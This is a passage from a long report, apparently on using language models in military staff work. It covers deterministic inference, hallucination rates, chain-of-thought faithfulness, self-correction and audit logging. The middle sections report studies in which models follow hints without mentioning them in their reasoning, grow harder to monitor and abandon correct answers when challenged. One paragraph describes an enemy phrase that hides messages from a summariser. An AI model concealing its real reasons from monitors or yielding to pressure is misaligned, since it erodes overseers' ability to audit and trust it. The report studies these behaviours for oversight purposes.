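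To compare answers, the researchers used software that matches words by their meaning in context. Identical texts score 0 for inconsistency and unrelated ones score about 1. In a first test on ordinary texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

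Each of the five models tested gave recommendations that differed from one another in substance, and some pairs had almost nothing in common. GPT-4 was the least consistent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were in between. The advice varied less later in the crisis, after an American ship had misfired and killed Chinese personnel.

They also set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than random sampling had. Even at temperature 0, a staff could therefore get different recommendations if two officers worded the same question differently.

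All of these models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The experiment also cannot show that any of the advice was bad, since a good adviser might offer different sensible options on different days, and human advisers differ too. But a force could still use the method to test, in an afternoon, whether the wording of a request changes its current model's advice.

### Guessing, and tasks that succeed half the time

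The newest models differ greatly in how often they guess, rather than say they don't know, when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. According to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of those it could not answer correctly. In late October the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

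The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It answers about 24 of the other 40 incorrectly and declines 16, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model answers only 50 correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%. It answers two incorrectly and declines 48, so about 4% of the answers it gives are wrong. An intelligence analyst who can look things up elsewhere would be better off with the second model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

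These questions test a model's recall of its training data, so the rates do not apply to the brigade's summariser, which is given the forty reports. The rates are more relevant to Martell's soldier if he asks about equipment without giving the model the manual.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. However, a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

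The horizon for a stricter standard can only be estimated roughly from that figure, by assuming that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work. A model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 99% of the time on 23-minute tasks, and 99.999% of the time on 1.4-second tasks. If the doubling continued and the assumption held, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months.

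The assumption is crude because METR's tasks are mostly software work, and models fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. A planner who wants to know whether a model can be trusted with a four-hour job should have it do several hundred such jobs and count the failures.

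## Can the same input be made to give the same output?

On an ordinary shared server, a model given the brigade's forty reports twice will often produce different pages, even if a strict buyer has set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Engineers now understand most of the reasons, and a force that runs its own servers can get identical output with much less overhead than in 2025.

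### Why the text changes at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

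Computing a model's token scores takes billions of such additions, which run on graphics processors (GPUs) with many cores working in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server processes requests from many users in batches. A large batch has enough sums to occupy every core, so each core computes whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the results. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, so the total may differ in its last digits.

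The score that the brigade's model gives to "disabled" can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. This usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because the top token leads by a wide enough margin. But if "disabled" and "destroyed" are almost tied, a tiny change in score can switch the model's choice, which then affects everything it writes afterwards.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how a mismatch spreads through the output. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for the first hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretches in common.

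Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, argues that outputs differ because the batch size varies, which the user can neither see nor control. Many engineers used to blame parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but the post argues that this is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results down to the last bit, because the standard routines perform the operations in the same order for a given batch size.

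Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), however, found in *BlockLock* that one common routine on Nvidia's H100 chip caused the model to produce different texts from the same input even when it was handling only one request. The differences disappeared when they switched that routine off.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

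The lab fixed this by rewriting the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch-invariant computation. One of these routines handles attention, the step in which the model weighs the earlier tokens in its context. Ordinary software divides 1,000 earlier tokens into however many equal parts will keep the cores busy, perhaps four parts of 250. The rewritten routine always divides them into parts of 256, with a last part of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

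To measure the effect on speed, the lab timed 1,000 requests to a different and much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Each answer was about 100 tokens long.

| Version | Time | Added time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds | – | – |
| Deterministic, first attempt | 55 seconds | 112% | 53% |
| Deterministic, better attention routine | 42 seconds | 61.5% | 38% |

The 61.5% figure that later writers often quote is the added time, though the post itself does not state it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes it as a loss of throughput, and also attributes the 1,000 identical answers to Qwen3-8B. A force whose requests take 61.5% longer needs about 1.6 times as many machines for the same work, but if it lost 61.5% of its throughput it would need 2.6 times as many.

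LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the new routines to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Deterministic mode took 34.35% longer on average. The test again used Qwen3-8B, but with different hardware and longer answers, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

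### Number formats and long answers

Another approach is to reduce rounding errors. Most servers use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding. FP32, a 32-bit format, has much smaller gaps between numbers.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek varied most. On 30 competition mathematics problems in BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve set-ups was 9 percentage points, and its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither its accuracy nor the length of its answers varied. On a larger set of problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in BF16,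 compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The 9-point figure is less serious than it sounds because each of the 30 problems is worth more than three points. On the larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only one point. But the study does show that identical text is harder to get with long reasoning, which gives more chances for a near-tie. The outputs of the two models that didn't reason varied in length by about 100 to 200 tokens on the competition problems. Their difference from the reasoning models is partly due to the test, since Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

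FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision makes near-ties flip less often but does not rule out flips, so a buyer who wants a guarantee also has to fix the order of the additions.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities behind the text. They repeated each test 50 times with different requests in the batch. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula explains why. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

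p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the two scores. Suppose rounding shifts the difference between them by 0.125. If the tokens were tied, p rises from 50% to 53.1%. If p was already 99%, it rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Qi and colleagues recorded a shift of exactly this size, when one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and its rival overtook it. That is the smallest step BF16 can record for numbers of that size.

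Fu and colleagues found much the same pattern in all the models they tested, which had between 270 million and 12 billion parameters, and on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how vulnerable an answer is, because the probabilities show where the near-ties were. A brigade could use these probabilities to flag words for a human check. If the model gave "disabled" a probability of 48% and "destroyed" 47%, an officer should look at the original report even if the server is deterministic.

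### Cheaper ways to get identical text

Batch-invariant routines slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need them. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven had to give the same output every time, SGLang's deterministic mode cut this to 415.

LLM-42 lets the model write quickly in the ordinary way and then checks the result. After every few dozen tokens, the server recomputes them in a batch of fixed size, where the order of the additions never changes. It keeps the tokens that match, takes the recomputed token at the first mismatch and has the model continue from there. The user sees only checked text. With one request in eleven marked for checking, the server produced 911 tokens a second, and more than half of the requests never needed a correction. On long scientific papers,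 with every request marked, the server redid about 11% of the tokens.

Other engineers keep the ordinary routines but give the batch a fixed shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding, or filling empty places with dummy data. BlockLock also keeps the protected request in a fixed position.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the most recent figures. It reports that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between routines according to its load. The paper's software fixes those choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its rival vLLM. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong objection for a force that runs open models on its own machines.

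A military force that rents a closed model depends on the supplier to offer a mode that gives the same output for the same input. Hydari and Iqbal note that some suppliers let customers set a seed, the number that starts the random draws, but promise only to make their best effort to repeat outputs, because the servers behind the product change.

### What identical output is good for

Suppose the brigade's technicians install new server software that shouldn't affect the summaries. To check, they rerun 300 saved mornings and compare the new pages with the old ones. If the system is deterministic, any difference must come from the new software, but otherwise many pages will differ anyway. When Xin and colleagues gave a standard server 1,319 mathematics problems at three levels of load, the wording of the answers changed on 790 of them without any update. At that rate, about 180 of the brigade's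 300 pages would differ even if the update had no effect, and someone would have to read them.

Testers can use exact comparison only for changes that should not alter the text. A new model will reword nearly every page, so testers have to go back to counting serious errors.

The investigator of the farmhouse deaths, who changes one report at a time to find the cause, would also need to run each version only once. On an ordinary server she would have to run each version many times and compare how often the output left out the family. She can also check that the page in the file came from the approved model by running the request again and comparing the text exactly. A page that somebody edited afterwards, or that a cheaper model wrote, would probably not match.

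Reproducible output does not require a temperature of zero. LMSYS added a way to draw tokens at random from a seed, so that the same input and seed always give the same answer. A military force that saves the seeds can replay sampled answers too.

Detent's outputs match only on the same installation with the same fixed choices, so an investigator who replays a request a year later needs the old weights, the old software and the same type and number of GPUs. Hydari and Iqbal add that any live database or web page must also be frozen, or the second run is a different experiment. The deterministic mode must also have been on when the officer made the original request. If it is switched on only afterwards, the repeatable output may differ from the one the officer relied on.

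### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Determinism did not make the models in these tests better at mathematics. On the 1,319 problems, Qwen3-30B scored between 93.7% and 94.0% on a standard server and between 93.5% and 94.2% with Detent, a difference well within what chance would produce. The wording varied on the standard server, but this changed the final answer to only 33 problems.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions. It was consistently wrong on 18% of all the questions. An officer who reran one of those questions to check the answer would become more confident in the mistake.

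Determinism also does not guarantee the same output when someone words a question differently. The same forty reports in another order are a new input, and so is a request with a typing error. In crisis simulations by Shrivastava and colleagues, rewording a prompt at temperature zero could change a model's advice more than random sampling did.

Repeatability can also help an enemy who has found a phrase that hides his messages from the summary. On identical input the phrase will work every time, whereas with random sampling it might work only three times in ten. This advantage is limited because the enemy doesn't control the other thirty-nine reports in the context, so a phrase that always works in his rehearsals may still fail in actual use. Even a phrase that works three times in ten is dangerous to a brigade that receives it every morning. The remedy is to find and block such phrases,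 and testers can study them more easily if they work reliably.

### The argument against a single fixed answer

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, claim that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model computes many possible answers with different probabilities, so a buyer who sees only one learns little about the rest. In their experiments, tests that used one deterministic answer per prompt underestimated how often models failed when the prompt was rephrased or reordered. Rare dangerous answers appeared only when the researchers drew many samples and varied the prompts. Determinism also harmed methods that have a model reason through a problem several times and take the most common answer, because every attempt was the same.

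The figures from Pinhanez and colleagues support part of this. When they raised the temperature of a small Llama model from 0.3 to 1, its accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but the share of questions it consistently got wrong fell from 22% to 7%. The model still made mistakes, but its answers to those questions now varied between runs, so a user who ran a question ten times could see that the answer was doubtful.

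How much a tester misses depends on the settings that soldiers will use. In the earlier example of the damaged vehicle, the model wrote "destroyed" about once in fifty runs at a temperature of 1. A test at temperature zero would never show this error, and a tester who samples at temperature 1 needs about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the brigade also fields the model at temperature zero, on a deterministic server, the error will not occur on that input in service either. The danger comes from testing at zero and then using the model at 1, which armed forces can avoid by testing at the settings they will field.

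Near-ties are the harder case. A deterministic server resolves each one the same way every time, but a slightly different report may change the result. Testers can check for this by varying the reports, which they should do anyway.

Joshi and colleagues criticize determinism in their title, but their evidence counts against relying on one answer per prompt. A deterministic server with seeds can produce 1,000 different answers to a prompt and repeat any of them. Testers can then see the full range of failures and reproduce the worst one for the engineers. Joshi and colleagues come close to granting this, since they distinguish identical output from a stable spread of answers and from stable meaning, and call identical output "extremely valuable" for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

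Accidental variation from server load is also a poor way to explore the range of a model's outputs. Nobody chooses how large the variation is, it changes with the time of day, and it may produce the interesting answer only eight times in a thousand. Deliberate sampling shows the range much faster.

### Which uses need identical output

The need for identical output depends mostly on what people will later have to do with the answer. The main military uses are listed below by how serious an error would be.

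| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Summaries and drafts | A low, measured rate of serious omissions; the wording may vary |
| Intelligence analysis | A bounded range, with several runs on important questions so that analysts see disagreement |
| Planning | A bounded range, since staff want different options to choose from |
| Targeting support | A tightly bounded error rate, and output that investigators can reproduce exactly |
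| Commands that software or a weapon carries out | Identical output for identical input, plus hard limits on what the command may do |

Targeting support is the use most likely to justify the slower speed of deterministic output. The people who examine a wrongful strike benefit if the system would produce the same list again, although an officer working under time pressure does not. A force could therefore mark targeting requests for deterministic treatment, as LLM-42 allows, and run the headquarters' other requests at full speed.

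When a model issues commands, a small difference in its text can change the action taken. Qi and colleagues sent a model 188 requests that called for an instruction to another program. Changing only the shape of the batch altered two of the instructions, or about 1%, which would be unacceptable in a fire-control system. Such a fault is also hard to fix if engineers cannot reproduce it.

But a weapon in the field almost never receives the same input twice, because the light changes, the target moves, and each camera image differs from every one in the tests. Guaranteeing the same output for identical inputs gives very little assurance about how the weapon will treat the next image, so its safety has to depend on limits that hold whatever the model produces, such as an area outside which the weapon cannot fire.

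## Does written reasoning make an answer more reliable or easier to audit?

A deterministic server can reproduce the page that left out the family in the farmhouse, but the page doesn't show how the model produced it. A chain of thought seems to show this and often improves the answer, but Johansson and Riihonen called it unacceptable in a military context.

### How writing out the steps helps

Suppose a planner asks whether a convoy that leaves at 11:45 can cross a bridge before engineers close it at 13:30. The bridge is 45 km away, and the convoy needs a 40-minute refueling stop. A model that answers immediately must do all the arithmetic while computing a single token. If it writes out the steps, each result goes into the context, where the next step can use it.

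The steps also let a reviewer find mistakes that a bare "yes" would not reveal. The model might write that 45 km at 50 km/h takes 54 minutes, add the stop, and conclude that the convoy arrives at 13:19. An officer who knows that the trucks manage only 30 km/h on that road can correct the speed and get 13:55, which is too late.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared the same models with and without reasoning on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and FRAMES, which asks questions that combine several facts.

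| Model and test | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Hallucination without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% | 64.9% | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 16.9% | 32.8% | 25.1% | 25.9% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all four cases, with the largest gain for GPT-5 on multi-step questions. But with reasoning, Gemini also hallucinated far more often on SimpleQA, perhaps because it tried to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

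How much chain of thought improves accuracy depends on the baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that many models write out their reasoning even when told not to. With chain of thought, the most accurate of their 36 models scored 2.7 percentage points higher than when they asked it for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when they forced it to give one. This also matters to anyone who wants to ban reasoning, because 29 open models that the researchers told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

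According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), written reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, formal logic and algorithms, but does little for simple factual questions and can make the answers worse. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 90% without reasoning and 82% with it on *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters. A brigade that wants a model to copy grid references from reports into a table might do better with reasoning off, if the supplier allows it.

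Reasoning also gives little protection against false information. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) added helpful, irrelevant or misleading material to questions. With nothing added, reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points and a Hunyuan model's by 13.0. With misleading material, Qwen's gain shrank to two or three points, and when Hunyuan received two misleading items, it did worse with reasoning than without it. If an enemy plants a false report, a model may therefore give a wrong answer and a careful argument for it.

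### Whether the reasoning gives the real reasons

A model's explanation can be sensible and still leave out what decided the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts earlier tests of whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and other biases in a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested models trained to reason. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time,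 and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a supposed leak from the answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had previously chosen the hinted answer 35.5%. Senior people's opinions and earlier drafts are common in a headquarters, and they resemble the two kinds of hint that models acknowledged least.

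These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A buyer can't learn much from a supplier's "faithfulness score" without knowing which hints and which judge produced it.

Whether the user can see the reasoning makes a larger difference. By a simple keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An officer who receives only the final answer would have missed most of the mentions of the hint that an investigator could find in the reasoning.

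Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with simple hints and with hints that a model had to work out. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance, and often did not mention them. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of unmentioned use, 38 points above chance. With the harder hints, its rate fell to 5 points above chance, and most models' rates fell to about chance. Opus 4.8 often followed the harder hints too, but it almost always mentioned them in its reasoning.

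This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide when the model needs it to reach the answer. But a task that requires written working from one model may not require it from another. On multiplication of long numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Dhoot and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training and found that how openly it acknowledged hints changed between stages. A force that relies on the reasoning therefore has to repeat such tests on each new version of the model.

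The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Safety researchers had already said in September that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

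Some researchers think the hint experiments judge written reasoning too harshly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead because a model may mention a hint that did not influence it. An officer's account of a decision would not list every influence either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two more modest tests, which check whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step the answer needed. The convoy calculation passes both, and the officer could use it to find the wrong speed even if other things had also influenced the model.

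The brigade's staff need to distinguish checking the model's argument from finding out what caused its answer. Suppose the operations officer types that the colonel thinks reports 12 and 31 describe one incident. The model merges them and cites their matching grid references. Anyone can confirm that the references match, but the model might have kept the reports separate if the officer hadn't mentioned the colonel. To find out, staff have to run the request again without the remark.

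Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer doesn't reliably establish the reason. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, three US Army scientists writing for the Modern War Institute, describe an officer at an Army workshop who worried about recommending a course of action to his commander without being able to say why the software had chosen it. They write that any reason the model gave could be another hallucination. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own errors can fail to match the models' accuracy and confidence in other sessions. The officer would be safer showing his commander the distances, fuel figures and reports behind the plan, which both of them can check.

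### Revising a draft and being asked to revise it

A model can backtrack in its reasoning without anyone telling it that it is wrong. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning on mathematical problems. The models often recovered within the same answer, including some that developers had not trained to reason at length. The only drawback of this backtracking for the user is a longer wait, and forbidding it would leave more errors uncorrected.

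When a user asks the model to reconsider, she introduces a doubt that may be unfounded. *Room to Reconsider* gives a formula for when this pays. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and k the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps only if a is below the break-even accuracy, c / (c + k). The first three rows of the table come from that paper, and the last row comes from Saadat and Nemzer's test of "Are you sure?".

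| Model | Right answers spoiled (k) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Break-even accuracy | Actual accuracy at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, replies up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B, replies up to 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | 66% |
| OLMo-2 7B, science questions | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 14% | 67% |

Only the first model gained from the challenge.

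The formula implies that questioning an accurate model can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose the brigade's model gets 97% of its pages right and responds to doubt as Qwen3-4B did with long replies. If the officer routinely asks "Are you sure?", the model will correct 1.3 pages in every hundred and make 13.2 correct ones wrong. To avoid a net loss, it would have to abandon fewer than about 1.3% of its right answers. Stronger models may manage this, but a buyer has to measure whether they do.

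*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that very small models, when challenged, abandoned right answers at three to five times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even at equal rates, a challenge lowers accuracy if the model was right more than half the time.

A challenge is also most likely to change a model's answer in the cases that staff are most likely to challenge. Huang and Zhang compared moral cases on which a model's answers were divided with cases on which it always gave the same answer. A mildly worded contrary opinion shifted the models' answers about 40 points more on the divided cases. If the evidence on reports 12 and 31 is evenly balanced, the officer's opinion may determine what the model writes, and she may then take the page as confirmation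 of her view.

### Which checks work

Self-review works best where a model can test its answer against clear conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task rose from 76% to 94%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of the answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so the review did not improve its accuracy.

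The question "Does the page account for all forty report numbers?" resembles the logical formula, and "Have you left out anything important?" resembles the multiple-choice questions. This comparison is a guess, since Stav and colleagues did not test summaries. For the first question, a short program can count the report numbers with less computation than a model.

Outside information makes revision more dependable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven correction methods, including one that they ran both with and without tools such as web search. On questions that require several facts, the models averaged 80.8% before any correction, 69.5% when they reviewed their work without tools, and 88.0% when they reviewed it with tools. Part of the gain probably comes from finding facts that the models lacked rather than from judging their own work better.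 Another method raised the average to 85.5% without tools, so self-review alone can also help. The models are now old, and those with built-in reasoning gained little from extra rounds of correction, which took them a lot of time.

A wrong second opinion can make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered correctly, then showed it a written argument for a wrong option. The seven models, all with reasoning off, abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by seven percentage points on average. A force that has one model criticise another's summary could therefore replace an accurate summary with a persuasive but wrong one. The critic should have to cite a specific line in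 a report that someone can open.

Staff can also avoid showing a model its own first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that models cling to their initial choices yet give too much weight to advice that contradicts those choices. If the officer doubts the page, she can have the model summarise the forty reports again in a new session, compare the two summaries, and open the relevant report wherever they differ.

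### Delay, length and the hurried reader

In Young's tests, the median length of a model's reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a server would generate that much text in 8 to 38 seconds. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about two and a half to twelve minutes to read it. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and reasoning about forty reports could be much longer.

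For staff work, reading the reasoning takes far more time than producing it. At one target every four minutes, nobody would read twelve minutes of text about each. The experiments on faithfulness used software or patient researchers to look for the hint, so they are weak evidence of whether a tired officer would notice it. He may even trust a page more because it comes with a long argument, without reading the argument.

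Reply length also varies between requests, which makes it hard to plan for deadlines. In *Room to Reconsider*, half of Qwen3-4B's replies were shorter than 396 tokens, but one in ten ran past about 857. Cutting replies off is risky. The model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when replies hit the 1,024-token limit, compared with 12.4% when it could finish. Some of that difference must come from harder questions needing longer replies, but a force that sets a time limit should still test the model with that limit in place.

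For the brigade, a page that gives the source report's number for every sentence would better help a hurried reader. The officer can then open report 12 and check one claim in half a minute. She can't tell from the report numbers what the page leaves out, so a program should also list any reports the page doesn't cite.

### An audit record that does not rely on the model's account

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator needs evidence that exists whether or not the model produced an explanation. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, which is broader than reading its reasoning. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle does not expressly require a log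 of each session, so the brigade would have to specify one. The log needs six timestamped entries.

| Entry | What the brigade stores |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact version of the model and of everything else that determined its behaviour that morning |
| Full input | The standing instructions, all forty reports in the order sent, and every message the officer typed |
| Sources retrieved | A copy of each document the search program added, as it read at that moment |
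| Output | Every draft word for word, and the page after people edited it |
| Checks made | Each check that a program or a person carried out, and its result |
| Human action | Who approved the page and when, who received it, and what they used it for |

Ordinary software around the model should write this record. Johansson and Riihonen doubted that language models were suitable for keeping operational logs, a use suggested by Copilot, and a log written by the model can omit the same things as its summaries. The record needs little storage. Forty reports of 700 tokens come to roughly 110 kilobytes of text, so the record for a year of morning pages takes up about 40 megabytes, or a few times that with drafts. It contains everything sensitive in the reports, so the brigade has to protect it as carefully as the originals.

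Suppose report 27 mentioned the family at the farmhouse. The investigator first looks for report 27 in the stored input. If it isn't there, someone or some program failed to send it, and the model could not have included the family. If it is there but the first draft leaves the family out, the model omitted them. If the draft mentions them and the approved page doesn't, the stored versions show whether a later draft dropped them or a person cut the line. The checks may show that a program listed report 27 as uncited at 05:20 and that a captain dismissed the warning. From the last entry, she can learn whether the officers who chose the target that afternoon knew they were working from a page written for the morning briefing.

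She can establish all this without asking the model anything. If the supplier discloses the reasoning, the brigade should store it with the draft, because it may help her decide what to check. For example, if it contains the line "report 27 is routine civilian movement, omit", she could test that lead by rerunning the request with report 27 reworded.

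## Can behaviour that depends on context be kept within what was tested?

Rewording report 27 can change the page even if the model is frozen, and tomorrow's reports will form a context that the testers never tried.

### Why nobody can switch in-context learning off

Suppose the staff want a model to label each report "urgent" or "routine". They put four labelled reports at the top of the prompt, each in the form "Report: ... Label: ...", and then add a fifth that stops after "Label:". The model has learned in training to continue patterns in text, so it gives "urgent" and "routine" high scores as the next word. Which scores higher depends partly on which examples the new report resembles.

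Instructions and reports affect the model's output through the same calculation. For example, the instruction "Keep to the wording of the reports" raises the scores of words that appear in them. A model that ignored its context could not summarise anything, and because the weights are the same every morning, only the context can make Tuesday's summary differ in substance from Monday's.

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) suggests that an army could freeze a model so that it doesn't even learn in context. This would make it more predictable but much less flexible. Taken literally, the proposal would leave no usable language model. But a force can ban typed examples and corrections. For example, the brigade could replace the chat box with a button that sends the night's reports with a fixed instruction.

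Reports placed in a model's context can act as examples. If thirty of them end with "no further action", the model may become more likely to write the same about the thirty-first. A workable requirement would limit the kinds and amounts of material that staff can put into the context, and would have testers try the model across the full range allowed.

### The order of the examples

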